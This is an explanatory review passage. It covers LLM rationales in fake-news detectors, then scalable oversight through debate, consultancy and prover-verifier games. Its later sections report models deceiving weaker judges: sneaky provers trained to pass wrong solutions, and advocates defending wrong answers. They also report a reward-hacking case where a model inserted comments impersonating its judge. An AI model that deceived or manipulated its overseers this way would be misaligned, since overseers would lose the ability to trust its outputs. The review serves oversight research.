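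Next, a small network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) predicts GPT-3.5's verdict from the rationale alone. This trains the rationale encoder to recognize which verdict a text supports:

$$\hat m_t=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\mathrm{MLP}(R_t)\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{pt}=\mathrm{CE}(\hat m_t,m_t)$$

Here m_t is the actual verdict and CE is the cross-entropy loss. Another small network predicts whether the rationale is useful:

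$$\hat u_t=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\mathrm{MLP}(f_{x\to t})\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{et}=\mathrm{CE}(\hat u_t,u_t)$$

The label u_t is 1 if GPT-3.5's verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A third network produces the gate weight w_t, which scales the news features that the rationale selected:

$$w_t=\mathrm{MLP}(f_{x\to t}),\qquad f'_{t\to x}=w_t\,f_{t\to x}$$

The usefulness score and the gate are separate, but both come from the same vector. The usefulness labels can therefore improve the features the gate uses, but the gate learns its weight from errors in the final verdict.

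ARG then adds the gated vectors from both branches to x, a summary of the news item's own features:

$$f_{\text{cls}}=w^{\text{cls}}_x\,x+w^{\text{cls}}_t\,f'_{t\to x}+w^{\text{cls}}_c\,f'_{c\to x}$$

The subscript c marks the common-sense rationale. The three weights in this sum are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that stay the same for every item, whereas the gate weights change from item to item. A classifier turns the sum into a verdict, and the total loss is

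$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}\left(\mathrm{MLP}(f_{\text{cls}}),y\right)+\beta_1(\mathcal{L}_{et}+\mathcal{L}_{ec})+\beta_2(\mathcal{L}_{pt}+\mathcal{L}_{pc})$$

where y is the true label, and β₁ and β₂ set how much the auxiliary tasks count.

As the equations are written, every vector in the final sum consists of news features. A rationale affects the verdict by directing attention within the news item and by setting the gate. It can't directly add a fact that the item doesn't contain.

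### A gate with one number

Suppose each vector is a single number, and positive numbers point to "fake". The student's own feature is −0.5, the rationale contributes +1.0, and the probability of "fake" is sigmoid(3f), where

$$f=-0.5+w\times 1.0$$

| Gate w | Combined feature f | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.23 |

The rationale wins with a gate of 0.9, and the student's own evidence wins with a gate of 0.1.

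The training data determines which value the gate takes. Imagine that many training items have exactly these features, and that a share r of them are fake. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals r, which requires

$$w=0.5+\frac{1}{3}\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The gate settles at 0.9 if 77% of these items are fake and at 0.1 if 23% are. It has learned how often rationales like this one were right when the student's own evidence contradicted them.

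### What the gate adds

The table shows macro F1 for ARG and its alternatives. The simple combination joins the news features with the rationale features and passes them to a classifier, without attention or a gate.

| System | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| Simple combination | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG without verdict prediction or usefulness evaluator | 0.769 | 0.780 |
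| ARG without verdict prediction | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| ARG without usefulness evaluator | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| Oracle vote | 0.908 | 0.878 |

Nearly half of ARG's gain over BERT comes from simply joining the features. The usefulness evaluator adds only 0.003 in Chinese and 0.008 in English. Measured by accuracy, that gain is about six news items in each test set, and Hu and colleagues report no margins of error. Predicting GPT-3.5's verdict adds more in Chinese (0.011) but less in English (0.004).

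The oracle vote counts an item as correct if BERT or either of GPT-3.5's two single-perspective verdicts was right. This standard is very easy to meet when there are only two possible answers. BERT's accuracy in Chinese was 75.4%, and replacing both GPT-3.5 verdicts with coin flips would still give an oracle accuracy of about 94%. Hu and colleagues treat the gap between ARG and the oracle as room for improvement, but the oracle's score of 0.908 mostly reflects frequent disagreement among the three predictions and doesn't show that a gate could learn which one to use.

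GPT-3.5's verdicts were both wrong on 20.4% of the items that ARG got right and BERT got wrong. The rationales may still have helped on these items, because a rationale can draw attention to a revealing phrase even when its verdict is wrong. Some of these corrections may instead be chance, since two separately trained detectors always differ on some items.

### Working without the rationales

ARG needs two new rationales for every item. To avoid this cost, Hu and colleagues distilled it into ARG-D, which reads only the news. ARG-D starts with ARG's news encoder and classifier, and an added network learns to imitate the combined features that ARG computes with the rationales:

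$$\mathcal{L}_{kd}=\mathrm{MSE}\left(f_{\text{cls}},f^{d}_{\text{cls}}\right)$$

ARG-D learns to imitate ARG's features by minimizing the mean squared error (MSE) between its features and ARG's, and it also trains on the true labels. It scored 0.771 in Chinese and 0.778 in English, keeping a little over half of ARG's gain over BERT.

The two versions can also work together. ARG-D handles every item first, and the system requests rationales only when ARG-D has low confidence. Hu and colleagues sent 23% of the Chinese items to ARG and matched the score of 0.784 that ARG achieved alone. For 100 items, this takes 46 rationales instead of 200. Items on which ARG-D is confidently wrong never reach ARG, but this did not lower the overall score in this test.

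### FactGuard's two branches

*FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes ARG's usefulness labels, which depend on whether the large model's verdict was right. Its more serious objection is that these labels can discard good information from a rationale that reached the wrong verdict. It also objects that nobody knows whether the verdict is right when a new item arrives. This objection is weak by itself, since any trained predictor has to work without labels after training.

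Their system, FactGuard, first has a large model extract the topic and main content of a news item. This removes some of the writing style, which the author of a fake story can easily imitate. Cross-attention then relates the extract to GPT-3.5's common-sense rationale, which He and colleagues took from ARG's data. Two branches each produce a vector f_i and a gate w_i, and FactGuard joins the results:

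$$w_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\mathrm{MLP}(g_i)\right),\qquad f_{\text{llm}}=\left[w_1 f_1;\; w_2 f_2\right]$$

Here g_i comes from running the cross-attention in the opposite direction. As in ARG, separate predictions ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ train alongside the gates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{usability}}=\mathrm{BCE}(\hat w_1,0)+\mathrm{BCE}(\hat w_2,y_{\text{llm}})$$

BCE is cross-entropy for two outcomes, and y_llm is 1 if GPT-3.5 classified the item as fake. The target for the first branch is always 0, which is meant to limit the influence of a poor judge. The target for the second branch is high when GPT-3.5 classified the item as fake, on the theory that a contradiction it detected deserves attention. Neither target depends on whether GPT-3.5 was right.

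| System | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| FactGuard | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| FactGuard without its usability module | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| FactGuard with ARG's usefulness module | 0.782 | 0.775 |
| FactGuard without the common-sense rationale | 0.770 | 0.779 |
| FactGuard-D (reads only the news) | 0.788 | 0.790 |

FactGuard's module raised the score by more than 2 points in both languages. ARG's module was slightly better than no module in Chinese and slightly worse in English, so a correct verdict again seems to be a poor sign that the rationale is useful. GPT-4o-mini is newer than GPT-3.5 but was no better as a judge on these datasets, scoring 0.725 and 0.691.

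The comparison with ARG is less clear. FactGuard's English score depends on encoding the text with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. With BERT, FactGuard scored 0.784, slightly below ARG. In Chinese, switching from BERT to RoBERTa lowered its score from 0.801 to 0.764. The choice of encoder therefore matters about as much as the gate. All the results also come from a single random seed.

One of He and colleagues' examples, a fake story about an actor's grandson who got rabies from the family dog, also raises doubt about what the gate responds to. Without the usability module, FactGuard failed to use GPT-3.5's correct verdict of "fake". But the rationale printed with the story discusses a celebrity couple's relationship problems. This may be a mistake in the appendix. If it isn't, the gate helped by giving weight to a rationale for the wrong story, perhaps because of the rationale's general criticism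 that the message names no credible source.

### When a correct verdict hides bad reasons

Filtering rationales by whether their final answer is correct lets through more unsound ones when answers are easy to guess. ARG's usefulness labels share this weakness because there are only two possible verdicts.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, examined the individual steps. They removed one step e_l at a time from a rationale E and measured how the probability of its verdict ŷ changed for a claim x:

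$$\Delta_l=\log P(\hat y\mid x,E)-\log P(\hat y\mid x,E_{\setminus l})$$

A negative Δ means that the step made the verdict less likely. In rationales with correct verdicts, 42.85% of the steps were negative on average. In rationales with wrong verdicts, 41.55% were negative, and those steps pointed towards the truth. The shares are almost the same, which supports He and colleagues' objection that a wrong verdict doesn't make the whole rationale useless. However, a sound step can score near zero if another step repeats its point, and a false step can score highly if it is persuasive.

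Stronger reasoning models didn't give more helpful rationales in this study. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b wrote more checking steps than ordinary models of similar size and was more likely to call claims fake. Wang and colleagues suggest that one suspicious step among many can be enough to make the model call a claim fake. A gate trained on GPT-3.5's rationales could easily give the wrong weight to rationales written this way.

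### Filtering before the student reads

Another approach is to improve the rationales before they reach the student. In *DIFAR*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added rationales from four earlier methods to three trained detectors of misinformation that combines text and images. They tested on four datasets, and the detectors' scores fell in 32 of the 48 combinations of method, detector and dataset.

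The proposed method, DiFaR, asks GPT-4o for five separate analyses, covering sentiment, propaganda tactics, the objects in the image, a description of the image, and whether the image matches the text. One filter then scores each sentence by how well Wikipedia supports it, and another by how closely it relates to the article. Each filter keeps the higher-scoring half. The detectors average the features of all the sentences they receive, without a gate. The table shows F1 in percent on FineFake, one of the four datasets.

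| Rationales | CLIP | CAFE | COOLANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| From one plain request | 73.0 | 73.8 | 76.7 |
| Five analyses, unfiltered | 72.7 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| One analysis, filtered | 72.6 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| Five analyses, filtered | 77.1 | 80.2 | 81.2 |

Plain rationales lowered the scores of two detectors and barely helped the third, while DiFaR's rationales improved all three. Scores varied by about 2 points between test splits, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, asking for varied analyses and removing weak sentences both seem to help.

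A filter of this kind either fully accepts what it checks or fully rejects it. Its rules don't depend on the teacher's past accuracy, which helps if the teacher changes. But Wikipedia has little information on breaking news, and a sentence can be true and relevant but still misleading. For example, the statement that Jesse's floor measures 165 square feet would pass both filters.

For recent events, the available evidence is often unreliable too. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore retrieve unverified reports and have a language model write explanations for both possible verdicts. The system breaks a claim into smaller ones, such as "contaminated water will reach the sea" and "all salt comes from the sea". It then compares how informative and sound the competing explanations are. The method relies on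 the true side usually having better evidence, which is plausible for rumors that people repeat carelessly, but less so when someone has planted detailed false reports.

### What weight a rationale deserves

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out how far a rational student should move towards an outside answer. Let r be the probability that the source is right. When the source proposes answer v, a student using Bayes' rule should change the log-odds of v against another answer y by

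$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}-\log \nu(v\mid y)$$

where ν(v | y) is the probability that the source gives v when it is wrong and the truth is y. With only two possible verdicts, a wrong source can give only one answer, so the second term is zero and the source's reliability is all that matters. In the example with one number, a gate of 0.9 adds 2.7 to the log-odds of "fake". That is the right amount for a source that is correct 94% of the time. A gate of 0.1 suits one that is correct 57% of the time.

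With more possible answers, the kind of error the teacher makes also matters. Suppose a student gives 149 a probability of 0.6 for Jesse's carpet and 165 a probability of 0.3, and a teacher that is right 80% of the time answers 165. If half of the teacher's errors on such problems come from leaving out the carpet Jesse already owns, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favor of 165. If only 1% of its errors are of this kind, the odds are 200 to 1. A good gate should therefore give less weight to an answer that looks like one of the teacher's usual mistakes.

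Whether to ask for a rationale at all depends on the student. Let G be the student's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. Kawada and Kellis show that when P⁺ is greater than P⁻, consulting the source helps only if its reliability exceeds

$$\bar r=\frac{G-P^-}{P^+-P^-}$$

If these three accuracies are 0.75, 0.95 and 0.45, the source must be right more than 60% of the time to help. For a better student with 0.90, 0.98 and 0.60, it must be right more than 79% of the time. A source that is right 70% of the time therefore helps the first student and harms the second. The same reasoning applies to a single student that is good at some items and bad at others, so always consulting or never consulting can't be its best policy. This supports Hu and colleagues' policy of requesting rationales only where ARG-D is unsure.

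Prompted models don't weigh suggestions this way. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, models gave their own prior beliefs only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight Bayes' rule requires. On logic problems, they adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), adding a gate condition changed the overall results of four recent models by at most 2.4 points. A separately trained gate at least directly affects the answer.

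### When the source changes

ARG and FactGuard train and test on rationales that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to the same prompts, so the rationales contain the same kinds of mistakes in training and testing. Suppose the one-number gate settled at 0.9 because 77% of the relevant training items were fake. If the teacher or the news then changes so that only 40% are fake, the gate still gives "fake" a probability of 0.77. The student therefore labels all these items fake and is wrong on 60% of them. Correcting the gate requires new labeled examples.

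Such changes are likely in news. *Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems like ARG rely on large models whose knowledge is frozen, so the models invent details about new events. Its proposed system labels a few items from each new event and uses them to update both the large model and the small one. The large model gets an extra set of parameters for each event, while the small one also retrains on stored examples of old events.

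Some gates can respond to change without new labels because they measure the source's condition each time it is used. *When to Trust Memory* (2026) describes a forecasting system that combines a memory of past patterns with a second branch. Its gate generally gives memory more weight when the retrieved patterns resemble the current situation and agree with one another. On energy data, as the test data moved further from the training data, memory became less accurate and the gate gave it less weight.

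*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) has a simpler gate for a model that adapts to new data while staying close to its original version, the source:

$$R=\max(0,\,1-H)$$

H is the entropy of the source's predictions, scaled so that it equals 1 when every answer is equally likely. On one very hard benchmark, the source was right only about 1% of the time, but earlier methods still pulled the adapting model towards it at full strength. The gate removes this pull when the source is completely uncertain.

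Neither gate would stop a confidently wrong source. If a source gives a false verdict a probability of 0.99, H is only about 0.08 and the gate is 0.92.

A learned estimate of reliability can also stop working on new data. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system that extracts information from images and estimates how far to trust the evidence for each result. After fine-tuning, signals from inside the network helped on familiar data but hurt on two unfamiliar datasets. With those signals, the system scored 0.636 and 0.739 at telling good evidence from bad, compared with 0.778 and 0.765 when it relied on external agreement without them. The internal signals still contained the necessary information, because a simple model trained on labels from the new data reached 0.911, while one trained on the old data scored 0.493, about the same as guessing. A gate may fail in the same way if the features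 that once marked a good rationale no longer do.

### When the source misleads

If a misleading teacher is wrong on 20% of items and the student accepts half of its wrong rationales, the teacher spoils 10% of the student's answers. If the teacher places the same number of errors on items where the student accepts 90% of them, it spoils 18%. Kawada and Kellis prove more generally that, for a fixed error rate, the most harmful source concentrates its errors on the wrong answers that the student is most likely to adopt. In their experiments with 12 models, suggestions were more persuasive when the model had already assigned them a high probability.

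Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing ARG directly in *CogniDir*. They left the news items unchanged and added misleading reader comments, which three language models wrote to distort facts, confuse the logic or manipulate emotions. The table shows ARG's F1.

| Dataset | Original comments | Misleading comments | Misleading comments, after training on similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
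| Weibo16 | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.820 |
| Weibo20 | 0.812 | 0.576 | 0.803 |
| RumourEval-19 | 0.712 | 0.440 | 0.609 |

ARG lost 24 to 27 points, so its gate did not make it robust. On Weibo16, two other trained detectors lost about 18 points and two lost more than 33. Training on misleading comments recovered most of ARG's losses, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly test comments from other models or prompts. The RumourEval-19 test set is also small, with 55 items.

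This experiment doesn't isolate the gate's effect. Hu and colleagues' design has no separate input for comments, so the comments must have entered with the news text or influenced the rationales. If they entered with the news, they corrupted the evidence the student should weigh the rationales against. The experiment also doesn't test ARG with the gate removed. A direct test would keep a trained ARG fixed, replace its rationales with ones written to support the wrong verdict, and record how the gate weights change.

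Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, created training data that would suit such a test. They gave a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters the true label of each news item and had it write one rationale that supports the label and one that undermines it. For a real report that the White House was lit in rainbow colors, the misleading rationale suggested a political motive and complained of missing evidence. Their system, NRFE, then learns to give the news and the sound rationale similar features, and to keep the misleading rationale's features apart:

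$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}1-\cos(f_x,f_r) & \text{if the rationale is sound}\\ \max\left(0,\cos(f_x,f_r)-d\right) & \text{if it is misleading}\end{cases}$$

The cosine measures the similarity between the news features f_x and the rationale features f_r, and d is the highest similarity that the loss leaves unpenalized for a misleading rationale. A gate could use this similarity to reject misleading rationales. But the rationales were written with knowledge of the labels, so testing NRFE on them would have been unfair. Zhang and colleagues instead tested a distilled version that takes only the news as input and therefore doesn't evaluate rationales. It reached 85.7% accuracy on the PolitiFact dataset, compared with 82.5% for BERT.

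## Can a weaker judge be protected from a persuasive but wrong explanation?

A gate learns from labeled examples when to rely on a rationale. Without such examples, a weak model has to decide from the argument itself whether to believe a stronger model. The models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested often gave up correct answers after reading a one-sided argument for a wrong one. Two possible safeguards are to show the weak model the opposing argument and to train the stronger model to write explanations that a weak model can check.

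Most of this research concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Researchers in this area call the weaker model the judge. As in weak-to-strong generalization, the judge's verdicts may be used to train the stronger model, but here the judge reads the stronger model's explanation first.

### One advocate or two

In consultancy, experimenters assign one strong model an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask the model questions. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying when an opponent can point out the lie. A model could also train by debating itself, so that each side faces a harder opponent as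 the other improves.

Suppose a judge has to choose between 149 and 165 for Jesse's carpet, and the consultant's assigned answer is 165. The consultant might argue that the room is 11 feet by 15, so covering the floor takes 165 square feet. That is true, but 165 is the wrong answer because Jesse already has 16 square feet of carpet. If the judge thinks to ask about that carpet, the consultant might reply that old carpet rarely matches new. In a debate, the judge also reads the argument of an opponent, who defends 149 by pointing out that the question is how much more carpet Jesse needs. The judge still has to decide who is right, but it doesn't have to find the omission itself.

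A judge that always believed the consultant would be right half the time. Its accuracy in consultancy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_{\text{right}}+a_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where a_right is how often it believes a consultant with the right answer, and a_wrong is how often it rejects one with the wrong answer.

### The 2024 experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both arrangements on QuALITY, a set of difficult reading questions. The debaters and consultants could read and quote from the story, typically about 7,000 tokens of science fiction, but the judge could not read it. A program marked which quotes were genuine. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a selection step picked the most persuasive. The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent.

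| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap for a judge that couldn't.

However, consultancy was an easy baseline to beat. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Its accuracy was 54%, which implies that it believed about 94% of the consultants arguing for right answers and rejected only about 14% of those arguing for wrong ones.

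The judge's disadvantage in this experiment was also unusual, because it lacked only the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that in Khan and colleagues' tests, quotes alone helped the judge more than quotes and arguments together. Genuine quotes may therefore have helped the judge more than the arguments did. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct.

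Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of two-option questions. For three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. For the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Beating a judge that answers alone is a more demanding test, and the table gives the results for the eight text-only sets.

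| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

The middle two judges are the most relevant, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Debate helped them little or not at all once the missing article was no longer the problem.

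Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Even when a debate supplies the correction, the judge must be able to use it.

### When the consultant chooses its side

A real teacher usually argues for the answer it thinks is right, and is right more than half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant also argues for its own answer. Open debate adds an opponent who argues for the other option. On the text questions where everyone had the same information, Gemini's own answer was right 84% of the time.

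Judges in open consultancy were about as easily convinced when this answer was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, as these invented rates show:

| Protocol | Accepts a right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 20% | 78.8% |
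| Open debate | 82% | 60% | 78.5% |

The judge accepts a wrong answer on 12.8% of questions in open consultancy, compared with 6.4% in open debate, even though the two protocols look equal. If the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, open consultancy reinforces twice as many of the stronger model's mistakes as open debate does.

In the real experiment, the strongest judge was about equally accurate on these questions with open debate and open consultancy, while weaker judges did worse with open debate. When the judge couldn't see the article, it was more accurate with open consultancy. A user who only wants as many right answers as possible may therefore do better with a mostly reliable teacher and no opponent.

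### What current models add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the best evidence that debate can help a judge with full information. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A copy of that model acts as a critic, which can agree or disagree. The weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution with no critic present. The last column shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro F1 score.

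| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Judge's own solve rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In those cases, the critic could point to something specific, such as an input that makes a program fail.

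Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps a weaker judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. The judge's ability to solve the problem doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight. However, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, they describe the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge, and five pairings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

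Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. The critic is more like a second checker than an opponent, because it doesn't have to attack a correct answer. In every pairing, it came from the same model family as the judge, so it may miss the same errors, a possibility raised in the discussion under the post.

Results with other tasks are less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific developments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with consultancy. In most settings, weaker models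 had no gain comparable to the one people had with debate. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so people started below that level and finished only a little above it.

Very weak judges may do better when the strong models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did this, the weakest judge scored 6.3% higher on average than with debate, while two stronger judges scored 3.7% and 2.8% lower. A weak judge can probably follow a sequence of small agreements more easily than two polished arguments. But if both strong models share a mistake, the judge will see no argument against it.

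A judge can also resist a single deceptive advocate without an opponent's help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and had it defend wrong answers to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. The rate rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was told that the judge was a smaller model and asked to keep its defense convincing. This test doesn't show how often Haiku would have accepted right answers. Sonnet also wasn't trained against Haiku, and such training could reveal weaknesses that prompting doesn't.

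As of 2026, debate therefore protects a weaker judge only in some conditions. A second strong model helps when it can see errors the judge would miss and can point to something the judge can check.

### Training explanations that a weak model can check

The judge's task also depends on how the stronger model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

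Their alternative is a game between a small verifier and a large prover that plays two roles. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover tries to write wrong solutions that it accepts. Both are the same model with different prompts. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
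2. The provers train by reinforcement learning against this verifier, typically until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's right ones.

The models then return to their original parameters, but the next verifier's training data includes the latest deceptions.

The verifier gives each solution z to problem x a score V. It learns to score a correct solution z⁺ above an incorrect one z⁻ by minimizing

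$$\mathcal{L}_V=-\log\sigma\left(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\right)+\lambda V(x,z)^2$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and the second term keeps the scores close to zero. To compute the prover's reward, a program subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem, which gives V′. The reward is then

$$R=\begin{cases}s\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where s is +1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and −1 if it doesn't.

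For example, suppose the verifier gives three solutions to Jesse's problem the scores below, with an average of 1.2.

| Solution | Score V | V′ | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, answers 149 | 2.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Confusing, answers 149 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Clear, answers 165 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The helpful prover gets its worst reward for the confusing solution, even though the answer is right. This pushes it to write clearly, but it can also reduce its accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, and it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognize errors.

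Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained new sneaky provers to attack verifiers of different sizes. From the second round on, a verifier built with one hundredth of the prover's computation resisted these attacks for the 8,000 training steps allowed. A verifier built with one thousandth remained open to some attacks until the fifth round. Training became unstable when the verifier had only one ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

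People benefited too. By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover's solutions were right more often. They were still right less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

They suggest that the tax arises because the prover has to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives these jobs to two models. The solver trains only to be correct, and the translator turns the finished solution into one a weaker model, the verifier, can check. A faithful translator argues for the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator is shown the right answer so that it can argue for a wrong one. At the game's theoretical equilibrium, the faithful translator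 keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones.

For the problem about Jesse's carpet, the solver could fill a page with false starts, and the translator would give the judge just two lines, 11 × 15 = 165 and 165 − 16 = 149. A clear solution may also be better training text for a small student, but Kirchner and colleagues measured only how well verifiers and people could judge the solutions. Their game also needs a known answer to every training problem, so it is hardest to use on problems without known answers, where a weak judge most needs help.

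### Does winning mean being right?

Debate and prover-verifier games both reward a strong model for convincing a weak one. If persuasion is easier to learn than accuracy, this training could produce the persuasive but wrong explanations it is meant to prevent.

Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where the persuader has no opponent. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when their assigned answer was right, perhaps because the story under debate contained better quotes for it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only slightly.

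In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate and found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. Yet the debaters' rebuttals seemed to play no part in the judge's decisions. Part of the benefit came from seeing arguments for both answers, since the judge also did better when it could compare two separate consultancies, in which a model argues for one answer without an opponent. The rest may have come from training with an opponent, which seemed to discourage the models from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

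Style can still sway a judge when an opponent argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study used only four stories. The manipulated debates were also chosen because they had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the techniques may be less effective in debates that weren't selected this way.

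A model can gain the most from fooling a judge on the hardest questions, because it is wrong most often there. A judge can't approve more than 100% of answers, so its approval rate can exceed the model's true accuracy by at most 1 minus that accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time can therefore gain at most 5 percentage points by fooling the judge, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses a bound of this form to predict which settings are vulnerable to this kind of deception.

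Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this problem during training on competition-style mathematics. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite voted eight times on each. The reward was the share of favorable votes. Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions.

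In debate, a critic trained alongside the solver and received a reward of 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used an answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak. This stability could matter more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

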